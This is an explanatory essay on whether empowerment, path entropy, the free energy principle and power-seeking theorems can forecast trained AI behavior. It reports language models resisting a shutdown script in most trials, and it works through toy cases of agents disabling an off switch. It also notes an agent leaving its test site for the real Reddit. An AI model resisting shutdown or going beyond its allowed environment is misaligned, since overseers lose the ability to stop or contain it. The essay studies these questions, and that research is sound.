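# Can general principles of intelligence predict how trained AI systems behave?

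## What it takes for a principle to predict a trained system

Several researchers have proposed general principles of intelligence, which are mathematical statements about what any capable agent, natural or artificial, will tend to do, whatever its task. The proposals come from robotics, physics, neuroscience and AI safety research, and most predate the use of language models as agents. Trained AI systems are an obvious place to test them, because researchers can run such a system thousands of times and record everything it does.

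Suppose an agent trained to do arithmetic is working through a list of problems on a computer. Partway through, it receives a message that a script will switch it off before it reaches the end. The agent has permission to edit the script. Will it edit the script?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran nearly this test, as Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave thirteen leading language models a series of math problems and told them, midway, that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

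Four proposals bear on the arithmetic agent. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) suggests that organisms without a specific goal act as if they prefer situations where their actions can most affect what they later sense. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) suggests that adaptive behavior comes from a push toward situations that keep the widest variety of future paths open. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing can be described as keeping its observations unsurprising under a model of the world. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most possible goals. This is a formal version of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means,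 such as survival and resources.

Three of these principles point toward editing the script, but for different reasons. An agent that is off can't influence anything, so it has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues equate with death. They hypothesize that natural evolution leads organisms to avoid that state. Being off also closes most future paths, but the argument that a system would avoid this rests on a generalized thermodynamic force and simulations of four small mechanical systems. Turner and colleagues have a proof, but it concerns perfect agents. The free energy principle makes no prediction until someone specifies the agent's model. Editing the script avoids surprise if the model makes continued work the expected course, but stopping avoids it if the model makes stopping on schedule the expected course.

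### How training produces an agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to another state. For the arithmetic agent, the state might be the current problem plus whether the off switch still works, and the actions might be to answer or to disable the switch. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count, so the total for a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

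An optimal policy gets the highest possible expected total reward for a given reward function and discount factor γ. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each problem it solves, each problem takes one step, and a switch will shut the agent down after the current problem. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it earns 1 point. If it spends this step disabling the switch, it earns nothing now and 1 point at every later step, assuming the problems never run out. Those later points are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is larger than 1 exactly when γ is above ½. At γ = 0.9, they are worth 9 points, so the optimal policy disables the switch. Subtracting 10 points for tampering lowers that total to −1, and the optimal policy then leaves the switch alone. So whether even a perfect agent disables the switch depends on the reward function and the discount factor.

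Trained policies need not be optimal. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make actions followed by high reward more likely. It can only do this in the situations that come up during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a toy agent that was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. In training, there were more boxes than keys. When researchers gave it more keys than boxes, the agent kept competently collecting keys, most of which were now useless. Someone who knew only the reward function would have predicted the wrong behavior.

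A language model goes through more stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that it may follow a quiz question with another, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions usually appear one after another in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same kind of training to a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses (*Controllable AI*, 2026). Preference tuning uses people's choices between pairs of the model's own answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to imitate those choices and supplies the reward. *What Broke & Why* notes that this second network can wrongly reward flattery and padding.

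When a program can check the answer, which is especially easy in arithmetic, developers can do without the second network. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for training the language model Mellum 2 this way. Every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous automatic check, and noise in a learned judge could have swamped the signal. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the usual method. The model produces a group of answers to one problem, a rule-based checker scores each against a reference, and training makes the answers that scored above the group average more likely. If two of eight answers are right and each earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, and training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely.

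The terms of reinforcement learning can be applied to language models in more than one way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats text generation as a Markov decision process, so the state can be the text so far and the action can be the next token. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the action can be a whole response. How the action is defined matters for any principle about open options, because a model choosing among thousands of tokens may have only two or three sensible commands available.

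A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, a terminal or browser executes it, the output is added to the text, and the model writes the next command. The agent's off switch can be an ordinary file. If training rewarded only right answers and the agent still protects that file, the behavior could come from the pretraining text, the current instructions, or a strategy that happened to earn rewards. A general principle of intelligence is another possible explanation.

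### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory recur in the proposals. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, while an outcome with probability 0.1 has a surprise of about 3.3 bits. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

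Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. For example, suppose a lamp matches the position of its faulty switch 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. If a fair coin toss sets the switch, the lamp is on half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

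If the same person leaves the switch up all day, the lamp still flickers, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the mutual information between switch and lamp is zero because the switch position never varies. The amount of information an agent's actions could convey can therefore differ from the amount they do convey. A lamp that blinks at random, with no working switch, has the full 1 bit of entropy even though nobody controls it, so an agent may have no influence over a varied future. Pretraining directly lowers average surprise over the tokens of the training text by improving the network's predictions, whereas an agent could also lower surprise by changing what it observes.

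### Objective, redescription, forecast

People put a principle of this kind to three uses, and much confusion comes from counting success in one as success in another.

Engineers can build a principle into a system as a training objective or a control rule. Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated a cart with a hanging pole and applied a force that pushed the cart toward more diverse future paths. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Nobody had programmed balancing as a goal, but the push toward diverse futures was part of the simulation from the start. The result shows how a system with that push behaves, but an agent trained to produce correct sums may not have it.

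An observer can also use a principle to redescribe behavior without predicting it. If the arithmetic agent edits the script, the observer can write down a model in which the agent expects to go on solving problems, so that the edit counts as avoiding surprise. If it stops, the observer can write down a model in which it expects to stop. Both models may be mathematically sound, but since there is one for each outcome, the principle rules out neither. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, accept that the principle alone has this limit. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself explain how to throw a ball. In their account, the falsifiable claims come from specifying a generative model, meaning a model of how the agent's observations arise. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022),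 in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, summarize the principle as the claim that any dynamical system can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference (revising beliefs in light of evidence by the rules of probability) about its surroundings, and ask how much that interpretation reveals about what the system does.

A forecast is a falsifiable claim, derived from the principle, about behavior that nobody built into the system. A principle can yield forecasts even if it only describes systems as acting "as if" they followed it. Salge and colleagues hold that we should be able to predict an organism's behavior from how that behavior would affect the organism's empowerment. To test a related hypothesis, that evolution increases empowerment, they propose evolving simulated agents toward a different objective and checking whether empowerment rises. Trained agents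 could be tested the same way, by rewarding them only for right answers and then measuring whether their empowerment rose.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a theory gains support from facts it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the debate. Ronald Giere argued that such facts give no support, since they could not have refuted the theory. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. If we draw many tickets and use them to estimate the share of black ones, the draws strongly support the estimate even though it was based on them. Howson seems right about urns, but his example works because we already have a trustworthy model of how drawing tickets works. We have no comparable model for the step from a general principle to a trained network, so forecasts made in advance deserve extra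 weight here.

### Four questions for each principle

- Which quantity is supposed to be high or low?
- For which agents?
- Which bridge assumptions, meaning premises that link the idealized agent of the theory to a system produced by training, does the forecast need?
- What observation would count against it?

The second question already narrows the candidate principles considerably. Salge and colleagues' behavioral hypothesis concerns organisms shaped by natural evolution. Turner and colleagues write about optimal policies and expect later work to extend the theory to learned policies.

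Bridge assumptions are easiest to see where an argument skips one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that writers often conflate: that something would help an agent achieve its goal, and that agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the arithmetic agent, "disabling the switch would allow more solved problems" is a claim of the first kind. Concluding that "it will disable the switch" requires further premises. The trained policy must pick up on the connection and favor more solved problems in a situation unlike its training, and nothing else it learned, such as following instructions, can outweigh that preference.

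It is hard to say which observations would count against a principle, because a failed forecast can always be blamed on a side assumption. Gershman (2019) argues in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* that if the free energy account fits the data badly, the fault could lie with the assumption that the brain is Bayesian, the particular algorithm, or the choice of probability model. Empowerment has a similar problem because it depends on how many steps ahead a researcher looks. Editing a script might add nothing to an agent's influence over the next step but a great deal over the next hundred, so a researcher who chooses the number of steps after seeing what the agent did can make almost any behavior fit.

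### When a rival explanation expected the same result

A forecast that comes true may still be weak evidence for the principle behind it. Under the law of likelihood, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence favors one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it was more probable under the first. Evidence that was equally probable under both favors neither, however striking it looks. Some philosophers include this comparison with rivals in their definition of a novel prediction. On this view, Einstein's account of a slow drift in Mercury's orbit counted as novel because the best rival, Newtonian mechanics, did not straightforwardly imply the drift.

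A more mundane rival explanation for the math-problem result is that the models had been told to solve the problems, and the shutdown got in the way. Thorstad finds the basic result unsurprising for this reason. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, think that models in tests like this may simply be wavering between contradictory instructions. They suggest a harmless comparison test, which involves telling a model to recommend dessert A, informing it that dessert B is better, and seeing whether it wavers there too.

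One follow-up partly separates the explanations. When Schlatter and colleagues added a prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. An agent loses just as much influence over its future by being switched off, whatever the prompt contains, so a pure empowerment maximizer should have resisted as before. An instruction-following account predicts the drop, though Grok 4 fits it less well.

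A sharper test would announce the shutdown only after the agent has finished every problem on the list, while leaving the script editable. The instruction to solve the problems would then give the agent no reason to change the script, but a general tendency to preserve influence or keep options open still would.

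## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can affect its future

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it will later sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) after noticing that very different agents benefit from having options before they know which ones will matter. They summarized this as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." For example, a chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and an Othello player should, other things being equal, prefer positions with more legal moves.

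They hypothesized that some measure of this kind helps individuals survive and so speeds up evolution. It would be the same for every species, and an animal could use it without a long history or any global knowledge of the world. Salge and colleagues explain why evolution might have produced such a measure. Natural selection gives too little feedback to fit an animal's behavior to every situation it might meet, but a general preference for having options could help even in new situations. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the idea as organisms acting to improve or maintain their empowerment. It also cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher.

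Salge and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which organisms behave as if they were maximizing empowerment, from a strong version, in which they actually compute it. They don't propose the strong version for biology. Predictions about trained networks also need only the weak version, since a network could favor states with many options without calculating its empowerment.

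### The definition

Suppose an agent in state s carries out a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and then reads its sensors, giving S′. Its n-step empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce between the two:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S′ | s)

Here p(aⁿ) is a probability distribution over action sequences. Communication engineers call this maximum a channel capacity, which is the most information a sender can reliably get through a noisy line by choosing messages well. In empowerment, the agent's actions are the message and its later sensor reading is the received signal.

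When nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on an open grid might sense its own position and be able to move in four directions or stay put. It can reach five cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it was, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent that is switched off stays off whatever it would have chosen, so it has one reachable state and 0 bits of empowerment.

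The corner also shows why the definition takes a maximum. An agent that picked each of its five actions equally often would stay put 60% of the time, because "stay" and the two blocked moves have the same result. Its actions would carry 1.37 bits. By choosing the two unblocked moves more often, it could make all three outcomes equally likely and raise this to 1.58 bits.

Noise lowers empowerment. The lamp switch that fails 10% of the time has a capacity of 0.53 bits. If it failed half the time, the capacity would be zero. Leaving the switch up all day doesn't lower the capacity, because empowerment depends on what the person could do with the switch.

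*Effective empowerment* is a separate quantity that depends on what the person actually does. If someone sets the switch up 95% of the time and down 5%, the lamp carries only about 0.12 bits of information about the switch. Most research on language-model agents measures effective empowerment, although the original hypothesis is about empowerment itself.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, splits the formula into two terms: I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A). Empowerment is high when the agent can bring about a wide variety of outcomes (high H(S′)) and each outcome follows reliably from its action (low H(S′|A)). The randomly blinking lamp adds nothing to any agent's empowerment because its variation doesn't depend on what the agent does.

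An empowerment-driven agent works out how much it could affect the world from each state, then heads for the states where that number is high. Salge and colleagues note that the distribution governing this behavior is different from the one that achieves the maximum in the formula. The formula therefore doesn't imply that the agent should act as variedly as possible. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about people, describing the maximizing distribution as a way to score a state, not a model of what the human will do.

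### How far ahead, and through which sensors

Any forecast from empowerment depends on the horizon n, the number of steps considered. On an infinite open grid, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 13 cells in two steps and 61 in five. Walls and objects affect empowerment only if they are within n steps of the agent. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent in a closet with walls one step away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field, and that the two differ only at longer horizons.

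Very long horizons have the opposite problem. In the 10-by-10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, depending on the cell. If the agent has enough time to get from any cell to any other, every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place over another.

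A small example shows how this affects shutdown. An agent is on the open grid, and a script will switch it off when the third step begins if the script is still active. The agent can move or stay as before, or use a step to permanently disable the script. It senses its position and whether the script is active.

| Situation | Two-step empowerment | Three-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Script active, agent can still disable it | log₂ 18 = 4.17 bits | log₂ 14 = 3.81 bits |
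| Script already disabled | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits | log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits |
| Agent off | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With the script active, the agent can reach 13 positions in two steps if it leaves the script alone and 5 if it spends one step disabling it, for a total of 18 distinguishable states. With the script already disabled, it can reach only 13, so its two-step empowerment is higher with the script active. Over three steps, the ranking reverses. Leaving the script alone leads to a single state, off, while disabling it leaves two moves, enough to reach 13 positions. That makes 14 states, compared with 25 if the script is already disabled. One step later, the deadline also falls within the two-step window, and two-step empowerment is then higher with the script disabled, at 3.70 bits compared with 2.58. An empowerment-seeking agent with a short horizon might therefore ignore a distant shutdown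 and act only when it is close.

The choice of sensors matters just as much. Klyubin and colleagues added a pushable box to their grid. When the agent could see the box, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent could control both its own position and the box's. When the agent couldn't see the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box blocked some of the agent's paths, which slightly lowered empowerment in nearby cells whether or not the agent could see the box.

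Empowerment is hard to apply to language-model agents because an agent's transcript normally contains every command it has written. Salge and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that can sense every action it has ever taken. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different sensor state, so all states get the same high score. A language-model agent is close to that case if its transcript counts as what it senses. An agent in an empty folder would then have as much empowerment as one with the administrator's password, provided both can type the same commands. Only being switched off would still lower the score. To forecast anything about passwords, files or money, a researcher has to define the state as something outside the transcript, such as the contents of the computer, and should do so before seeing what the agent does.

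The standard definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes all n actions in advance and observes the result only at the end. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* uses a closed-loop version, in which each action can depend on what has happened so far. This version seems to better fit an agent that reads the output of one command before writing the next. Salge and colleagues expected the choice to make little difference in most scenarios, though they cite an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback increased empowerment.

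### What it would forecast about a trained agent

Applying the hypothesis to AI requires assuming that training has the same effect on a network that natural selection supposedly had on animals. If so, an agent rewarded only for correct answers should prefer states with higher empowerment whenever its choice doesn't affect the reward. It should avoid dead ends, keep tools and permissions it has no current use for, and keep itself running after the work is finished.

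The restriction to free choices matters because trained agents can give up empowerment for reward. Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment-maximizing algorithm won't seek out a goal that lies in a state with low empowerment, but reinforcement learning can produce an agent that does. If the reward is in a corner of the grid, the agent can learn to go there and stay, giving up 0.74 bits of one-step empowerment. Salge and colleagues limit their claim to organisms "in absence of specific goals." The matching claim for AI is that when two routes earn the same reward, trained agents tend to take the one that leaves more possibilities open. If they took the more restrictive route just as often, that would be evidence against this claim.

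The argument from sparse feedback gives some reason to expect trained systems to prefer keeping their options open. When a program checks only the final answer, a long series of actions earns a single score, and a habit of avoiding irreversible steps could raise scores across many tasks. But training can also repeat the same kind of task so many times that a network learns what works there without any general preference. If every training episode ends on schedule and nothing afterwards affects the score, training never rewards the agent for having options at the end. A language model may also have learned the habit from human text, in which people often keep their options open. In that case the preference would come from imitation, and a model trained on different text might lack it.

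Many researchers have built agents that pursue empowerment directly. Salge and colleagues list successes such as balancing a pole and finding the center of a maze. As with Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart, the researchers supplied the preference, so these successes don't test the forecast. Simulated evolution that uses empowerment as its measure of fitness doesn't test it either, for the same reason. Klyubin and colleagues observe that the resulting agents would behave as though they maximized empowerment, even though they knew nothing about it.

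Some researchers have measured empowerment in game-playing agents trained on other objectives. For language models, one of the two closest tests uses a video game in which players discover new objects, and the other estimates effective empowerment from transcripts.

### People playing Little Alchemy 2

Both parts of the video-game evidence use *Little Alchemy 2*. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and lava and sea make primordial soup. There are 720 elements to find, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything.

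*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 online players to create new elements. The average player made 158 attempts and found 51 elements. The researchers tested whether people merely try elements they haven't used much or look for elements that will lead to more. They called the second strategy empowerment and scored each element by how many others it can help create. "Human" scores 83, while "Alien" scores 1 because it leads only to "UFO."

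That score differs from empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it because it has no probability distribution over actions, no maximization and no horizon. It also doesn't count everything the player could do next, since even a failed combination uses a turn and leaves a record. Both measures are based on the idea that some states open up more possibilities than others, but a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

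Players favored the high-scoring elements. They were more likely to use a new element immediately if it could lead to many others, a tendency almost absent in simulated random play. They were also more likely to keep playing after creating empowering elements. Recent successes by themselves made players more likely to stop, perhaps because people like to stop after a win. The empowerment effect vanished in a version of the game without meaningful names. People evidently used their knowledge of the world to guess that a human would be more useful than an alien.

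The researchers interpret this as an intrinsic drive, since the game gives no external reward. That is plausible, but the aim of the game is to discover elements, so a player who wants a large collection also has an ordinary reason to make "human" early. The finding about when people stop is limited evidence for an intrinsic drive, because someone who has just made a productive element can also expect more discoveries soon. Isolating a liking for options would require a version of the game in which having more options didn't help the player collect anything.

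### Language models playing the same game

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, gave the game to four language models from 2024. In each trial, a model saw the rules, its current elements and its past attempts, and chose two elements to combine. Over 500 trials, Llama 3.1 8B found 9 elements on average, Llama 3.1 70B found 25, GPT-4o found 35 and o1 found 177. Humans averaged 42 within 500 trials, which probably understates how well people would do with the full 500, since 90% of the players stopped earlier.

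To find out how the models were choosing, the researchers fitted a statistical model that used the trial number, an uncertainty score (higher for elements the player has seldom used) and an empowerment score to predict whether a player would pick a given element. The weight on empowerment was close to zero for Llama and GPT-4o, well below the human weight, and higher for o1 than for humans. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, pushed the weaker models toward less-used elements but had no clear effect on their use of empowerment.

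The empowerment score came from the neural network that Brändle and colleagues had trained to predict which combinations would work and how productive the results would be. For a combination of elements A and B, it is

E(A,B) = P(A and B combine) × Σᵢ P(result is i) × E(i)

where E(i) reflects how many further combinations element i makes possible. Pan and colleagues then adjusted the scores during play, raising an element's score after a successful discovery and lowering it after a failure. This makes the weight harder to interpret. A model that simply returned to whatever had worked recently would also appear to care about empowerment.

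To look for an explanation inside the Llama models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler features. In the 70B model, the feature that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2, and the link to the model's choices was strongest in layer 1. The feature that best tracked empowerment appeared only in layer 72, with a correlation of 0.55. They concluded that the model settles on a choice before it has processed which elements are productive, hence the phrase "thinking too fast" in the title. Switching off the empowerment feature reduced the model's already small reliance on empowerment, so the feature seems to matter. The evidence for the timing claim is weaker, because a correlation in an early layer doesn't show that the decision happens there. Every later layer still contributes to the output.

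When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, avoid repeats and look for combinations that would open up new ones, it found 43 elements, which was not a statistically significant improvement. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached roughly the human level. Better play seems to have come with reasoning training, though o1 and R1 differ from the other models in many other ways. The game had more than ten million downloads by 2021, so the training text of all these models may have included lists of working combinations.

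The results count against the claim that language models in general seek empowerment, since three of the four showed almost no sign of it. They also don't establish that o1 seeks it. The researchers told the models to discover new elements, and a model that can plan can work out that productive elements help with that. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 could simply be the ability to work this out. There seems to be no replication on 2026 models. If newer models also had high empowerment weights, that would fit the ability explanation as well as a general principle.

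### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Games with a known set of combinations are rare. Nobody can list all the states that an agent browsing the web might reach, and two pages with different wording may amount to the same state. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces EELMA, which estimates empowerment from transcripts alone.

It estimates effective empowerment, which they define as the mutual information between an action and a later state, given the current state:

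E(π) = average over visited states sₜ of I(aₜ; s* | sₜ)

Here π is the agent's actual policy, so the formula involves no maximization. The later state s* is a random number of steps ahead. Nearer steps are more likely, and a discount factor γ sets how quickly the probabilities fall off. Suppose typing a password makes an admin page four times as likely to appear as it usually is from that point. That page contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits, to the action's score. Averaging over all actions and later states gives the agent's effective empowerment.

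EELMA estimates this in several steps:

1. Collect many transcripts and draw triples from them: what the agent saw, what it did, and something it saw later.
2. Convert each text into a short list of numbers with a pretrained language encoder, which training adjusts so that different descriptions of the same state end up close together.
3. Train a network to pick out the true later observation from among others taken from different transcripts, using only what the agent saw at the time.
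4. Train it to do the same with the agent's action as an extra clue.
5. Subtract the first score from the second and average the difference over the data.

If knowing the action makes the future much easier to recognize, the agent's actions are shaping that future. If knowing the action makes no difference, the empowerment estimate is about zero.

EELMA was tested on text versions of two puzzles, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, where effective empowerment could also be calculated directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the direct calculation was 0.80 to 0.94, so EELMA put the states in nearly the right order. Its estimates are less dependable as absolute numbers. Some are negative, which true mutual information can't be, because the method only approximates the quantity from limited data. When another language model rephrased the Tower of Hanoi positions, the average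 estimate was 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295, but rephrasing did little harm on the grid.

In both puzzles, agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward. Preventing an agent from reasoning before it acted cut its effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. More memory of previous steps raised effective empowerment. Song and colleagues also calculated the maximum possible empowerment for puzzles of increasing size. As they added boxes or disks, the agents achieved a smaller share of that maximum and earned less reward.

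The web results are more mixed. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. Empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three sites, at 0.83 to 0.94, although each correlation is based on only four models. It showed no relationship with reward on the fourth, a shopping site, where the researchers suspect that agents could move around easily enough but had trouble reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but no simpler measure, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, exceeded 0.16.

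Some models had higher empowerment but performed worse. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 5 of 106, yet GPT-4o-mini had slightly higher empowerment (0.42 bits against 0.39). Qwen also had high empowerment there but performed poorly. It left the test site in 40% of its attempts, often for the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it reached inflated its empowerment score.

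Results were similarly split on tool use. Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests by calling software functions. On airline tasks, empowerment and reward both rose with model size, with empowerment going from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, empowerment fell as model size increased. All three models failed at least 93% of those tasks, and the smaller ones invented many kinds of invalid function calls, which produced many kinds of error message. Because these messages depended on the agent's actions, the estimator counted them as influence.

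### A motive or a capability?

Song and colleagues present effective empowerment as a stand-in for general capability, and they say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. Their mathematical argument supports that reading. Adapting a result by Vivek Myers and colleagues, they show that for patient agents

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where J is the agent's average reward over a wide range of possible goals, including a bonus for varied actions, and β measures how reliably it chooses the better action. High empowerment therefore implies high average reward. But the proof assumes an agent that already pursues whatever goal it has with some competence, and it treats all goals as equally likely. Influence over the future follows from being good at reaching goals. Nothing in the proof requires the agent to want influence.

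In one experiment, they removed the automatic login from a website's administration panel, so an agent had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o with a short memory managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. The estimator scored valid login entries at 0.27 bits on average and invalid ones at −0.09, even though the benchmark gave no reward for logging in. This suggests that the estimator can flag moments when an agent gains access to something, which could be useful for monitoring. But the result is weak evidence of why the agent logged in, because the assigned tasks were behind the login page and the standard prompt for these web tasks even gives the address of a page with the passwords.

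Effective empowerment is also a poor test of the original hypothesis, because an action can carry information only if it could have been different. If an agent always does the same thing in a given state, the mutual information between its action and the future is zero there, however drastic the consequences. In Song and colleagues' experiments, actions varied partly because the researchers assigned many different goals. An agent that disabled its shutdown script every time would have zero effective empowerment at that moment, while one that decided by coin toss would score higher.

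Klyubin and colleagues' hypothesis relates the states an agent moves into to how much it could do there. To test it, one would calculate how much the agent could do in each available state, then observe which state it picks when its task gives it no reason to prefer one. Even then, the result would depend on the measure, because Turner and colleagues' POWER, which averages a state's value over many reward functions, can rank the same states differently. Neither the Little Alchemy studies nor the transcript studies gave an agent that choice. They show that more capable agents often have more influence over their futures, which one would also expect if the agents were only trying to do what they were told.

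## Path entropy: keeping many futures open

Path entropy is the entropy of the distribution over the paths a system might take between now and some time horizon. It includes variety due to chance, whereas empowerment measures only the variety in the future that an agent's actions can bring about. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed that adaptive behavior comes from a force pushing systems toward states where path entropy is high.

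Path entropy is high for the randomly blinking lamp, even though nobody controls it. Summaries of the idea often blur this difference between path entropy and control. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, for example, described the idea as an impulse to seize control of future events.

### The force and the four simulations

Physicists already had a notion of entropic force. A stretched rubber band pulls back mostly because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the same reasoning to paths through time instead of arrangements at one moment:

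S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

X stands for the system's present state, x(0), and x(t) is a path it might follow over the next τ units of time. Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability of that path. The integral averages the surprise of all possible paths, and Boltzmann's constant k_B converts the result into physical units. The gradient ∇ points in the direction where path entropy rises fastest from the present state X₀, and T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force. *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* (Canessa, 2013) notes that Canessa had published similar relations between force and entropy a decade earlier.

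In the simulations, path entropy was calculated over the paths the system could take under random jostling by heat. The force moved a particle in a box to the center, as far as possible from the walls. In the cart-and-pole simulation, the force acted only on the cart. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain the pole's upright position by noting that, from there, the cart can swing it to any other angle with little energy.

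The other two simulations imitated tests of animal intelligence. In the tool puzzle, a large disc stood for an animal and a small disc for a tool. A second small disc sat in a tube too narrow for the large one. The large disc knocked the tool into the tube, which freed the trapped disc, and then pushed that disc around. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments pulled both ends of a string at the same time, which brought an object within reach.

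Besides supplying the force, the researchers chose its strength, its time horizon, the parts it acted on and the boundaries of the space. Interesting behavior appeared only when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics (enough to lift the pole, for example) and the horizon was longer than the system's natural time scale. For the cooperation puzzle, they set masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone, and starting positions so that the discs had to coordinate their timing. Animal researchers design their puzzles too, but the solution to both of these puzzles frees an object to move in many new ways, which is what path entropy rewards. Four examples of this kind give little idea of how often the same force would produce something useless.

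### Kappen's objection

The physicist Hilbert Kappen argued that the force in these examples should be zero. His derivation, in Kappen (2018), *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, assumes that time advances in steps and that the next state depends only on the current one. The entropy of a whole path of T steps is then the sum of the entropies of its steps:

S(x₀) = s(x₀) + Σ (t = 1 to T − 1) of the average of s(xₜ) over the states the system may be in at time t

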